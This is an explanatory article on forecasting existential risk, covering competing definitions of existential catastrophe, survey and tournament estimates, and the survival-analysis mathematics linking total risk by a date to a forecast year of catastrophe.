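# Forecasting existential risk: asking for the total risk or the year of catastrophe, and how definitions change the answers

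## What is an existential catastrophe, and what do forecasters ask about it?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors permanently worse off. Existential risk is the probability of such an event, though people also use the phrase for a particular threat that could cause one, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control. Since about 2000, philosophers, scientists, competitive forecasters and heads of technology companies have estimated this risk. Most have answered either how likely an existential catastrophe is by some date or in what year one will happen. Their answers differ widely, and they have often had slightly different events in mind.

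### The event

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the first widely used definition of an existential risk: one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) tightened this slightly by requiring that the extinction be premature and that the potential be for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Philosophers still argue over how to make such definitions precise, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the candidates.

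The plainest case of existential catastrophe is extinction, the death of all humans. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck at the end of the Cretaceous, might cause it, although ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive even that. But an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists two other ways for humanity to lose its potential: a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. A totalitarian world government that no one could ever remove would be such a dystopia.

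An event can also be a global catastrophe without being an existential one. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which he did not count as an existential risk because humanity would recover. One group of climate modellers, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, has since estimated that such a war could kill more than two billion people, mostly through famine (another group expects much less soot and a milder outcome). Two billion deaths would be about a quarter of humanity, far above the usual tournament threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. On Bostrom's view, that would still leave the long-term future open. Other authors use a lower threshold for a global catastrophe. One proposal that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is ten million deaths, roughly one-eightieth of the tournament figure.

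Bostrom's definition requires permanent harm, even though two billion deaths would already exceed anything in history. His reason comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's people and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent all later history, which might last another billion years.

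The U.S. Code (2022) defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition excludes an everlasting dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

### The two questions

The answer to "How likely is an existential catastrophe by 2100?" is a single percentage. This is the total risk, the chance that the event happens from any cause by the stated date. That date is the question's horizon.

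The question "In what year will an existential catastrophe occur?" overlaps with the question about total risk, but taken literally, it presupposes that a catastrophe will occur. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten can't express that by naming a year. The usual solution is a probability distribution over years, in which the forecaster divides 100 percentage points among periods. For example, a forecaster might put 2 points on the years before 2040, 5 on the next three decades, 3 on the rest of the century, and 90 on "later or never". Unlike a single year, this answer gives both a total risk, 10% by 2100, and the forecaster's view of when the danger peaks.

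### What the numbers mean

Global catastrophes are rare and the worst have never happened, so forecasters can't calculate these probabilities from past events, as an insurer can for house fires, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Natural hazards are a partial exception, because the genus *Homo* has a record of surviving them, and no comparable record exists for human-made dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a calculation from that record that puts the chance of extinction from natural hazards below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century.

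Forecasters give subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. Bostrom describes the relevant kind as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. A risk in this sense can be real even if people later learn that the catastrophe was impossible. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people could not be sure at the time.

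Bostrom argues that for poorly understood dangers, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening given such a mistake, then the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. This is one reason to be wary of very low forecasts, though it does not show how much to raise them.

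When a group answers, someone has to reduce the answers to one number, such as the median (the middle answer) or the mean (the ordinary average). In this field the two can differ widely. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1%, but the mean is a little over 13%, nearly all of it due to the person who said 60%. Most published figures are medians, which keep a single alarmed or careless respondent from setting the result but also hide that anyone gave such an extreme answer.

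A forecasting question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the outcome. Demographers could settle whether more than 10% of humans had died within five years. It would be much harder to settle whether humanity had lost its long-term potential, because people living after a collapse could not know whether their descendants would rebuild. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a general trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be settled cleanly and soon may have little to do with the end of humanity, while those that plainly matter may take decades to settle or be impossible to settle.

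The people who answer are mainly domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts study a relevant subject, such as nuclear weapons, disease or AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that typically resolve within about two years. It isn't obvious which group to trust on existential risk. The experts know more about the hazards, but they may have chosen to study them because they were already worried. The superforecasters earned their reputation on events such as elections and wars, which are very different from human extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concede in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events.

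### Where the numbers come from

One of the earliest group estimates came from a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. There Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, passed round an informal questionnaire and asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, each at up to three levels of severity. These were the medians:

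| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
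| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

People have cited the 19% estimate for years, though Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant "zero", in which case the published medians are too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more probability once someone has described it in detail. The respondents were not a random sample either, since they had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe. The sum of the eight single-cause medians for extinction, 17.6%, is a weak check on the 19%, because nuclear war also counts under "all wars" and medians need not add up to the median for the total.

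Changing the definition of the disaster can reverse the order of the threats, even when the same respondents answer the same questionnaire. Their median estimates make natural pandemics six times as likely as superintelligent AI to kill a million people, but only one-hundredth as likely to kill everyone. Going from a million deaths to extinction divides the median by 1,200 for a natural pandemic and by two for superintelligent AI. The respondents evidently expected some people to survive a plague but not a hostile AI.

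Later numbers come from public platforms, tournaments and expert surveys. Anyone can enter a forecast on a public platform such as Metaculus, which publishes a combined figure. Tournaments recruit forecasters, pay them and have them argue with each other. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which ran from June to October 2022 and whose main results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Expert surveys reach far more people, but each person gives the questions much less thought. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% saw a substantial risk of an extremely bad outcome, depending on how the question was framed.

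Personal estimates get most of the press. People in AI use "p(doom)" to mean a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who calls all such numbers wild guesses. Axios gives no end date for any of these figures. Bostrom also gave no end date in 2002 when he wrote that a probability below 25% "would be misguided".

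Published figures vary, and so do the methods behind them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed these methods in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* and found that researchers in the field often keep citing numbers from badly executed studies when more reliable estimates exist.

### Who uses them

Governments use estimates of extinction risk, sometimes without much notice. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a discount rate to reduce the value of benefits that arrive in the future. One reason to discount these benefits is that nobody may be alive to enjoy them. Bostrom points out that the review allowed for this by assuming an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which compounds to about 9.5% a century. That assumption affected the review's estimate of the value of cutting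 emissions.

U.S. law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years with expert estimates of "cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years". This is a total-risk question with a short horizon. The report must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the coming decade, and explain why, which is closer to asking for a date. The first report was due in December 2023, but the department published it about ten months late, in the autumn of 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024).

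Donors and researchers use these forecasts to choose between causes. Bostrom calculates that if Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. On that reasoning, even a crude estimate of which threat is biggest could redirect a great deal of money. Timing also matters, because a research programme that needs twenty years is a poor answer to a danger that peaks in ten. The total risk by 2100 doesn't show when the danger peaks.

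### The spread

Published forecasts of existential risk disagree widely. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that even the combined forecasts of whole groups can differ by more than a factor of ten, and instead offers a personal, "weakly-endorsed" estimate of 50% for AI by 2100. Individual figures differ even more. For AI alone, they range from the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

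Some of this is disagreement about the world. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same question about human extinction by 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 6% and 1%. But much of the literature compares estimates of different things. On engineered pathogens, ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts researchers who think extinction extremely unlikely with Ord, who gives one in thirty for the coming century. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, so it also includes a collapse that leaves survivors. The lowest and highest AI estimates also differ in what they measure. The superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would have killed everyone by 2100. Yampolskiy's number has no date and is for "doom", which some people use to mean extinction and others a loss of control over society.

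## How are the total risk and the year of catastrophe connected?

The total risk and the year of catastrophe can both be read from the same curve. Let F(t) be the probability that the catastrophe has happened by year t. F starts at zero and never falls. The total risk by 2100 is F(2100). To find a date, a forecaster picks a probability, usually 50%, and finds the year when F reaches it. For many people who forecast existential catastrophe, F never reaches 50%, so there is no such year.

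### From yearly risk to total risk

The mathematics comes from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* applies it to humanity, treating the species as a single patient. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by year t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that it happens at time t, given that it has not happened before then.

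The hazard rate determines the whole curve. Over a short stretch of time Δ, a humanity that has survived so far has a chance of about h(t)Δ of meeting the catastrophe, so

S(t + Δ) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ).

Getting to a distant year means multiplying one such factor for every short stretch along the way. When x is small, 1 − x is almost exactly e<sup>−x</sup>, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. As the stretches shrink, the product therefore becomes

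S(t) = exp(−∫h),

where ∫h is the area under the hazard curve from today to year t. Statisticians call this area the cumulative hazard. The total risk is F(horizon), which equals 1 − exp(−∫h) with the area taken up to the horizon.

The cumulative hazard and the total risk are nearly equal when they are small and differ more as they grow. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year it adds up to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386, which can't be a probability because it is more than 1. Gan considers monthly hazards because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1% a month. A company that stayed exactly at that cap would pass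 a total risk of 50% in under six years.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses "cumulative risk" to mean the area under the hazard curve, while U.S. law uses it to mean a probability. In the paper's sense, a cumulative risk of 2 is a total risk of about 86%.

### One in six per century

Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, so S(100) = 5/6. If we assume, just for the arithmetic, that the hazard stays constant and every century is as dangerous as this one, the hazard rate is −ln(5/6)/100, or about 0.18% a year. (Ord is among the writers who hope that the present danger is temporary.) Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167% a year, which is slightly too low because it compounds to only 15.4% over the century.

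At 0.18% a year, the total risk is about 9% after 50 years and 31% after 200. It passes 50% after about 380 years and reaches about 84% after 1,000. So the median year of catastrophe is almost four centuries away, even though a risk of one in six per century is arguably an emergency.

The same forecast yields two other "expected" dates. The mean waiting time is one divided by the hazard rate, about 550 years. The most likely year is the next one, since a catastrophe in any later year requires humanity to survive all the years before it. Sandberg's distinction between event density and hazard explains the difference. Event density is the probability that today's forecaster gives to each future year, and hazard is the danger facing people who are alive when that year comes. In this forecast, the event density falls steadily while the hazard stays constant.

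*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a machine-learning paper that uses the same formulas, notes that only a constant hazard is memoryless. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the median time to catastrophe is always 380 years, however long humanity has already lasted. The total risk by a fixed date shrinks as that date approaches. Someone who holds to this rate should give about 12.6% for the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100, and slightly less with each year that passes, even though their estimate of the hazard hasn't changed.

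Over very long horizons, total risk becomes far larger than yearly risk. According to a forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's work, he objects that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk often use a small cut in the cumulative risk, which can require an astronomical cut in the risk per century. One example is Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point. If it applies to the total risk over the next billion years, and the risk would otherwise stay at one in six per century, the average risk per century would have to fall to about one in 540,000. Cutting only this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is far easier.

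### When the catastrophe may never happen

A constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at the same 0.18% a year but halves at the end of every century. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives a shortcut for calculating the chance of surviving forever. If the chance of surviving each period is the previous period's chance raised to the power b, where b is less than 1, then surviving forever is as likely as surviving 1/(1 − b) periods at the original risk. Halving the hazard makes b one half, so surviving forever is as likely as surviving two centuries at the original risk of one in six per century, which is (5/6)², or about 69%.

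The curve of a forecaster who expects the danger to halve every century levels off at about 31%. The remaining 69% is the never mass, 1 − F(∞), the probability that the event never happens. A forecaster who expects constant danger thinks humanity is doomed eventually, but both would answer one in six to any survey about the next hundred years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has some chance of lasting forever only if the area under the hazard curve, out to infinity, is finite. A hazard can fall toward zero without meeting this condition. If it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, for example, the area still grows without limit and catastrophe remains certain.

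Statisticians call a distribution "improper" or "defective" when it leaves some probability that the event never happens. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) places this probability at T = ∞, where T is the time of the event. On that view, the forecaster has still assigned all 100 points, some of them to infinity.

A forecaster whose total risk never reaches 50% has no median year of catastrophe, because more than half of the probability is on "never" and so the median falls there. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite if "never" counts as an infinite wait, or undefined if "never" counts as having no date.

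Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the restricted mean instead, which is the area under the survival curve up to a cut-off. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* explains that this area is the expected time without the event within that period. At a risk of one in six per century, it is about 91 of the next 100 years. The restricted mean is a reasonable way to compare two forecasts, but reading it as a date would be a bad mistake, because even a forecast of no risk would give 100 years.

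Forecasters can also report the years in which the total risk passes chosen levels. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two such points instead of a median year. For the full automation of work, it gives 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Forecasters of existential catastrophe would usually need lower levels. At a risk of one in six per century, the total passes 5% after about 28 years and 10% after about 58.

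Taken literally, "never" is hard to defend. If natural hazards such as asteroids always leave even a tiny constant risk, the never mass is zero. Cancer researchers met this problem long ago, since nobody is immune to death. They use cure models, which split patients into a share p who will have the event and a share 1 − p who are "cured". Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the survival function as

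S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S<sub>u</sub>(t),

where S<sub>u</sub>(t) is survival among the uncured. When the event includes death from any cause, they read "cured" as meaning that the patient's hazard becomes negligible after long enough. Forecasters can read "never" the same way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do something similar by leaving natural hazards out of their model.

Cure models also need long follow-up. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues point out that when a study ends too early, the data can't show whether a patient who is still well is cured or has not relapsed yet. *No cure for cure models* calls it "wishful thinking" to infer what happens at infinity from the end of a finite survival curve. Forecasters of human extinction have much less evidence than a cancer trial provides, but estimating the total risk by 2100 avoids this problem because it requires no judgement about what happens after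 2100.

### The date, given that it happens

The cure model contains a way to ask about dates without forcing anyone to assume a catastrophe. First ask for the chance that the event happens, then ask when, supposing that it does. With a horizon, "happens" means "happens before the horizon", and the conditional date has the distribution

F(t)/F(horizon).

The total risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens by the horizon. Given that one does, the probability that it has happened by a particular year reaches 100% at the horizon, so this conditional curve always has a median year, however small the total risk. Multiplying the conditional curve by the total risk gives the original curve, which is the unconditional probability of catastrophe by each year.

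Here are three imaginary forecasters at the start of 2027. Each divides 100 points among periods and spreads them evenly within each period.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2049 | 8 | 1 | 64 |
| 2050–2074 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2075–2100 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Later or never | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Total risk by 2100 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median year, given catastrophe by 2100 | 2041 | 2084 | 2041 |
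| Year the total passes 50% | none by 2100 | none by 2100 | 2044 |

Anna and Ben give the same total risk, but their conditional dates are 43 years apart. Clara gives the same conditional date as Anna but thinks catastrophe is eight times as likely. A newspaper headline saying "forecaster expects catastrophe in 2041" would be roughly right about Clara but badly wrong about Anna, who gives a 90% chance of getting through the century without a catastrophe.

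Ben and Clara both put 8 percentage points on the years from 2075 to 2100, but they expect quite different hazards in those years. Clara gives humanity only a 28% chance of reaching 2075 without a catastrophe, so her 8 points amount to a hazard of about 1.3% a year. Ben gives humanity a 98% chance, so his amount to about 0.3% a year.

Sandberg uses "transition risks" for one-off dangers, such as the introduction of a new technology. The date of such a transition can change without changing the total risk. A transition with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe lowers the probability of surviving to 2100 by a tenth, whether it happens in 2040 or 2090. If it is delayed until 2101, it no longer counts toward the total risk by 2100, though humanity may be no safer. For ongoing dangers, which Sandberg calls "state risks", reducing the hazard early improves the odds of reaching any later date more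 than making the same reduction later.

The conditional date also depends on the horizon, often more than on the forecaster's beliefs about timing. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the median date is about 48 years away given a catastrophe within 100 years, and about 91 years away given one within 200 years. With a low, constant hazard, the conditional median always falls close to the middle of the period. So a forecaster with no view about timing, asked in 2027 about catastrophe by 2100, will tend to name a year in the early 2060s because of the end date in the question.

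### The 2020 LessWrong thread

In September 2020 the research group Ought ran a public exercise on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, hoping to collect forecasts of existential catastrophe that readers could compare. Participants used Ought's Elicit tool to draw a distribution over years by giving probabilities to intervals. They could also leave the start of an interval blank and enter the total probability up to its end. The forecasts covered any existential catastrophe, not only extinction, though at least one participant dated the catastrophe to the moment when it becomes too late to stop.

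The tool had no separate box for "never", so participants had to put that probability after 1 January 2120 and write in their notes how much of it they meant as "never". Someone who expected humanity to survive indefinitely and someone who expected catastrophe in 2150 could therefore submit identical graphs.

By 26 September, eight people had submitted probability distributions for the year of catastrophe. The average distribution had 19.3% of its probability before 2120 and 80.7% after, and the riskiest year was 2040. A constant hazard of about 0.2% a year would give the same total risk before 2120.

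The year 2040 is only the peak of the forecast, so it shouldn't be reported as the year in which forecasters expect catastrophe. If the participants had spread the 19.3% evenly, each year would have had about 0.2%. Even with three times that share, 2040 would have only about 0.6%, compared with 80.7% for "after 2120 or never". There is also no median year before 2120, because the average total of 19.3% is below 50%.

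Forecasts about AI also contribute a lot to the peak. At least two participants took their distribution for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks, and multiplied it by roughly a 50% chance that AGI would turn out badly. Another started from Ord's one in six, lowered it slightly, and then gave more weight to the years when others expected AGI. One participant was uneasy about the result, which implied seven-to-one evidence for the 2030s over the 2090s if the two decades had started out equally likely. The forecasts therefore weren't independent, and an average of eight of them is weak evidence for any particular year.

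Averaging complicates the date further, because forecasters with high totals have more influence on it. The average of Ben's and Clara's distributions has a total of 45%, halfway between theirs. But 80 of the 90 percentage points that fall before 2101 come from Clara, so the conditional median of the average is 2042, one year from Clara's and 42 years from Ben's. In the LessWrong thread, the participants most worried about catastrophe would likewise have had the most influence on where the peak fell.

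Averaging forecasts can make the danger appear to fall over time when no forecaster expects it to. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that fail partway through long tasks, explains how mixing groups with different constant hazards produces a combined hazard that declines. The same thing happens with forecasts. Suppose one person expects a constant hazard of 2% a year and another expects a constant 0.1%. The hazard in their averaged forecast starts at 1.05% a year and drops to about 0.35% after a century, because most of the worlds with the higher hazard have ended by then. The averaged forecast gives a total risk of 48% for the century. Averaging the two hazards first and then compounding would give 65%.

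One commenter in the thread combined Metaculus forecasts of whether a catastrophe would happen with forecasts of when, scaling the dates by the probabilities to get one curve. Researchers can also ask the same people both questions in a survey.

### Asking for the probability first

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for both a total probability and a year, for AGI instead of catastrophe, in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that it began in 2025. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated the year in which this would happen, assuming that it does.

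To meet this demanding definition, a commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it would have to cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

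If these were one person's answers, multiplying each conditional figure by 80% would give that person's unconditional forecast: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two points puts the 50% mark around 2057. So although this person's "median" is 2050, they would think it more likely than not that AGI will not have arrived by then. The gap is only seven years because the total is high. If the total were 40%, the same conditional answers would give an unconditional forecast that does not reach 50% before 2100.

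The dates are also less informative than they seem. A constant hazard that added up to 80% by 2100, about 2.2% a year, would put the conditional median at about 2050 and the quartiles at about 2037 and 2068. The experts' quartiles are a little closer together, but their median is the one a person would give if they accepted the 80% and had no further opinion about timing.

And these were not one person's answers. The median probability and the median date may come from different people, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose that three panellists answer like this:

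| | Event before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Elena | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Farid | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, but the panel's median forecast for 2050 is 19%. David thinks the event is almost certain but will come late, Farid thinks it is unlikely but would come early, and neither thinks it has much chance of happening by 2050. The medians would have combined correctly if ranking the panellists from highest to lowest probability had put them in the same order as ranking them from earliest to latest expected date. Readers can't tell from a published pair of medians whether the rankings matched, so 2057 should not be quoted as the experts' forecast.

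Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and roughly half from their disagreement with each other. A curve drawn through the median answers may therefore reflect how unsure a typical expert is but leave out much of the disagreement. To get the panel's median forecast for a given year, an analyst has to multiply each person's two answers together before taking the median.

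## Which outcomes count as existential?

Two forecasters can compare their curves only if both are forecasting the same event. This is fairly easy to ensure for extinction but harder for existential catastrophe, because philosophers define it in several ways and some of the disputed outcomes may be more likely than extinction.

### Lists of outcomes

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a civilisation of radically enhanced beings. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, posthumanity arrives but slowly loses what made it valuable.

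Bostrom's 2013 paper reorganised the list around "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, set out the four newer classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing or stays on a plateau.
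- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed way.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity but is ruined before it can fulfil its potential.

Ord's three classes are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, none of which refers to technological maturity. According to Cremer and Kemp, Ord uses "collapse" for a permanent return to life without agriculture. A permanent return to medieval farming would count as permanent stagnation for Bostrom, but not as collapse for Ord.

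### Definitions and their counterexamples

Lists like these need a principle to settle new cases. Greaves starts with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds it too broad. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, but an extinction that late would not be a catastrophe. It also would not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into a new species. Greaves therefore narrows the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

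A definition that counts only extinction leaves out disasters with survivors, such as a nuclear war that reduces humanity to subsistence forever. It can also pick out the wrong event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under this definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage came when the regime took over.

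Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, but "potential" is hard to define. If it means the value of the best future still possible, Greaves argues, hardly anything could reduce it, because even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. She also gives a more practical counterexample, a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, yet the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. Potential might instead mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible. Greaves rejects that reading too, since many of these scenarios are frightening precisely because people would not act well.

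Another option is to count any event that in fact brings about the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Greaves tests this definition with an example in which someone helps a stranger cross the road. The small delay affects which children people later have, and a century later this leads to a permanent tyranny. Under this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but possibly harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster. But it is a problem for anyone asking forecasters for the year of catastrophe, because the catastrophe would be dated to when the stranger was helped, a hundred years before the tyranny.

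Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value times its probability. This definition deals well with a dictatorship that people have a slight chance of escaping. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it destroys most of the expected value, and if the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a successful escape an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

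Under this definition, humanity can recover from an existential catastrophe, which changes the total risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a world dictatorship this century, with a 30% chance that people would eventually overthrow it. The total risk from dictatorship is 10% if any takeover counts, but 7% if it counts only when it proves permanent.

The definition also has to distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery of one. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship rules the world and people still hope to overthrow it. Only the inner circle knows that AI has made the regime impossible to remove. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Greaves's solution is to use counterfactual imaging, which considers what an event would bring about and ignores what it would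 only be evidence for. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

Old catastrophes raise a related problem. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since, then by 2023 everyone's expectations already include the loss, so the takeover no longer lowers expected value. The natural solution is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover. Anyone judging a forecasting question in 2100 would likewise have to reconstruct how good the future had looked before the event.

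Greaves also considers a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value as much as extinction would, but it wouldn't harm the long-term future. To exclude such cases, Greaves prefers a definition that requires an event to permanently destroy much of humanity's expected value, on a scale where immediate, painless extinction counts as losing all of it.

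Even this version can give odd results for pessimists. Greaves points out that when a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival may reduce expected value only slightly. Suppose a good future has a value of 100, permanent stagnation 10 and extinction 0, and any loss of more than half the expected value counts as existential. A forecaster who thinks a good future and stagnation equally likely expects 55, so stagnation would destroy 82% of the expected value. Another forecaster, who is 95% sure of stagnation and expects a good future otherwise, starts from only 14.5 and would lose 31%. The first must therefore report a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, while the second must report no risk despite thinking stagnation almost inevitable. A question writer could prevent this by fixing one baseline for everybody, but would then have to decide how good the future ought to be.

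The philosopher Émile Torres has criticised Bostrom's definition on several grounds. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) notes that Bostrom defined the term in more than one way. One definition is based on potential, and another uses a grid that classifies risks by scope and intensity. In the grid's later form, an existential risk is both "transgenerational", affecting every generation that could come to exist, and "terminal". *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres 2015), published two weeks after *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, proposes a replacement for the grid.

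Bostrom's two definitions can conflict. The 2002 paper describes a terminal harm as one that kills its victims or cripples their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. People happy on a technological plateau have suffered no such harm, yet Bostrom counts permanent failure to reach posthumanity as a crunch. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the field's first wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, in which failing to reach posthumanity would be a terrible loss.

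### Five hard cases

The table applies four of these definitions, read fairly literally, to five outcomes.

| Outcome | Premature extinction | Bostrom | Ord | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent plateau slightly above today's technology | No | Yes | Only if people can't leave it | Depends on the value of more advanced futures |
| Digital or altered descendants replace humans | No, if they are intelligent and sentient | No, if the result is desirable | No, if they count as humanity | Depends on how well they live |
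| Stable world dictatorship | No | Yes, if permanent | Yes | Yes, unless life under it is good |
| Slow, voluntary population decline to zero | Yes | Only if the choice is a mistake | Yes | Depends on the value of future lives |
| Loss of half the potential | No | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on the threshold |

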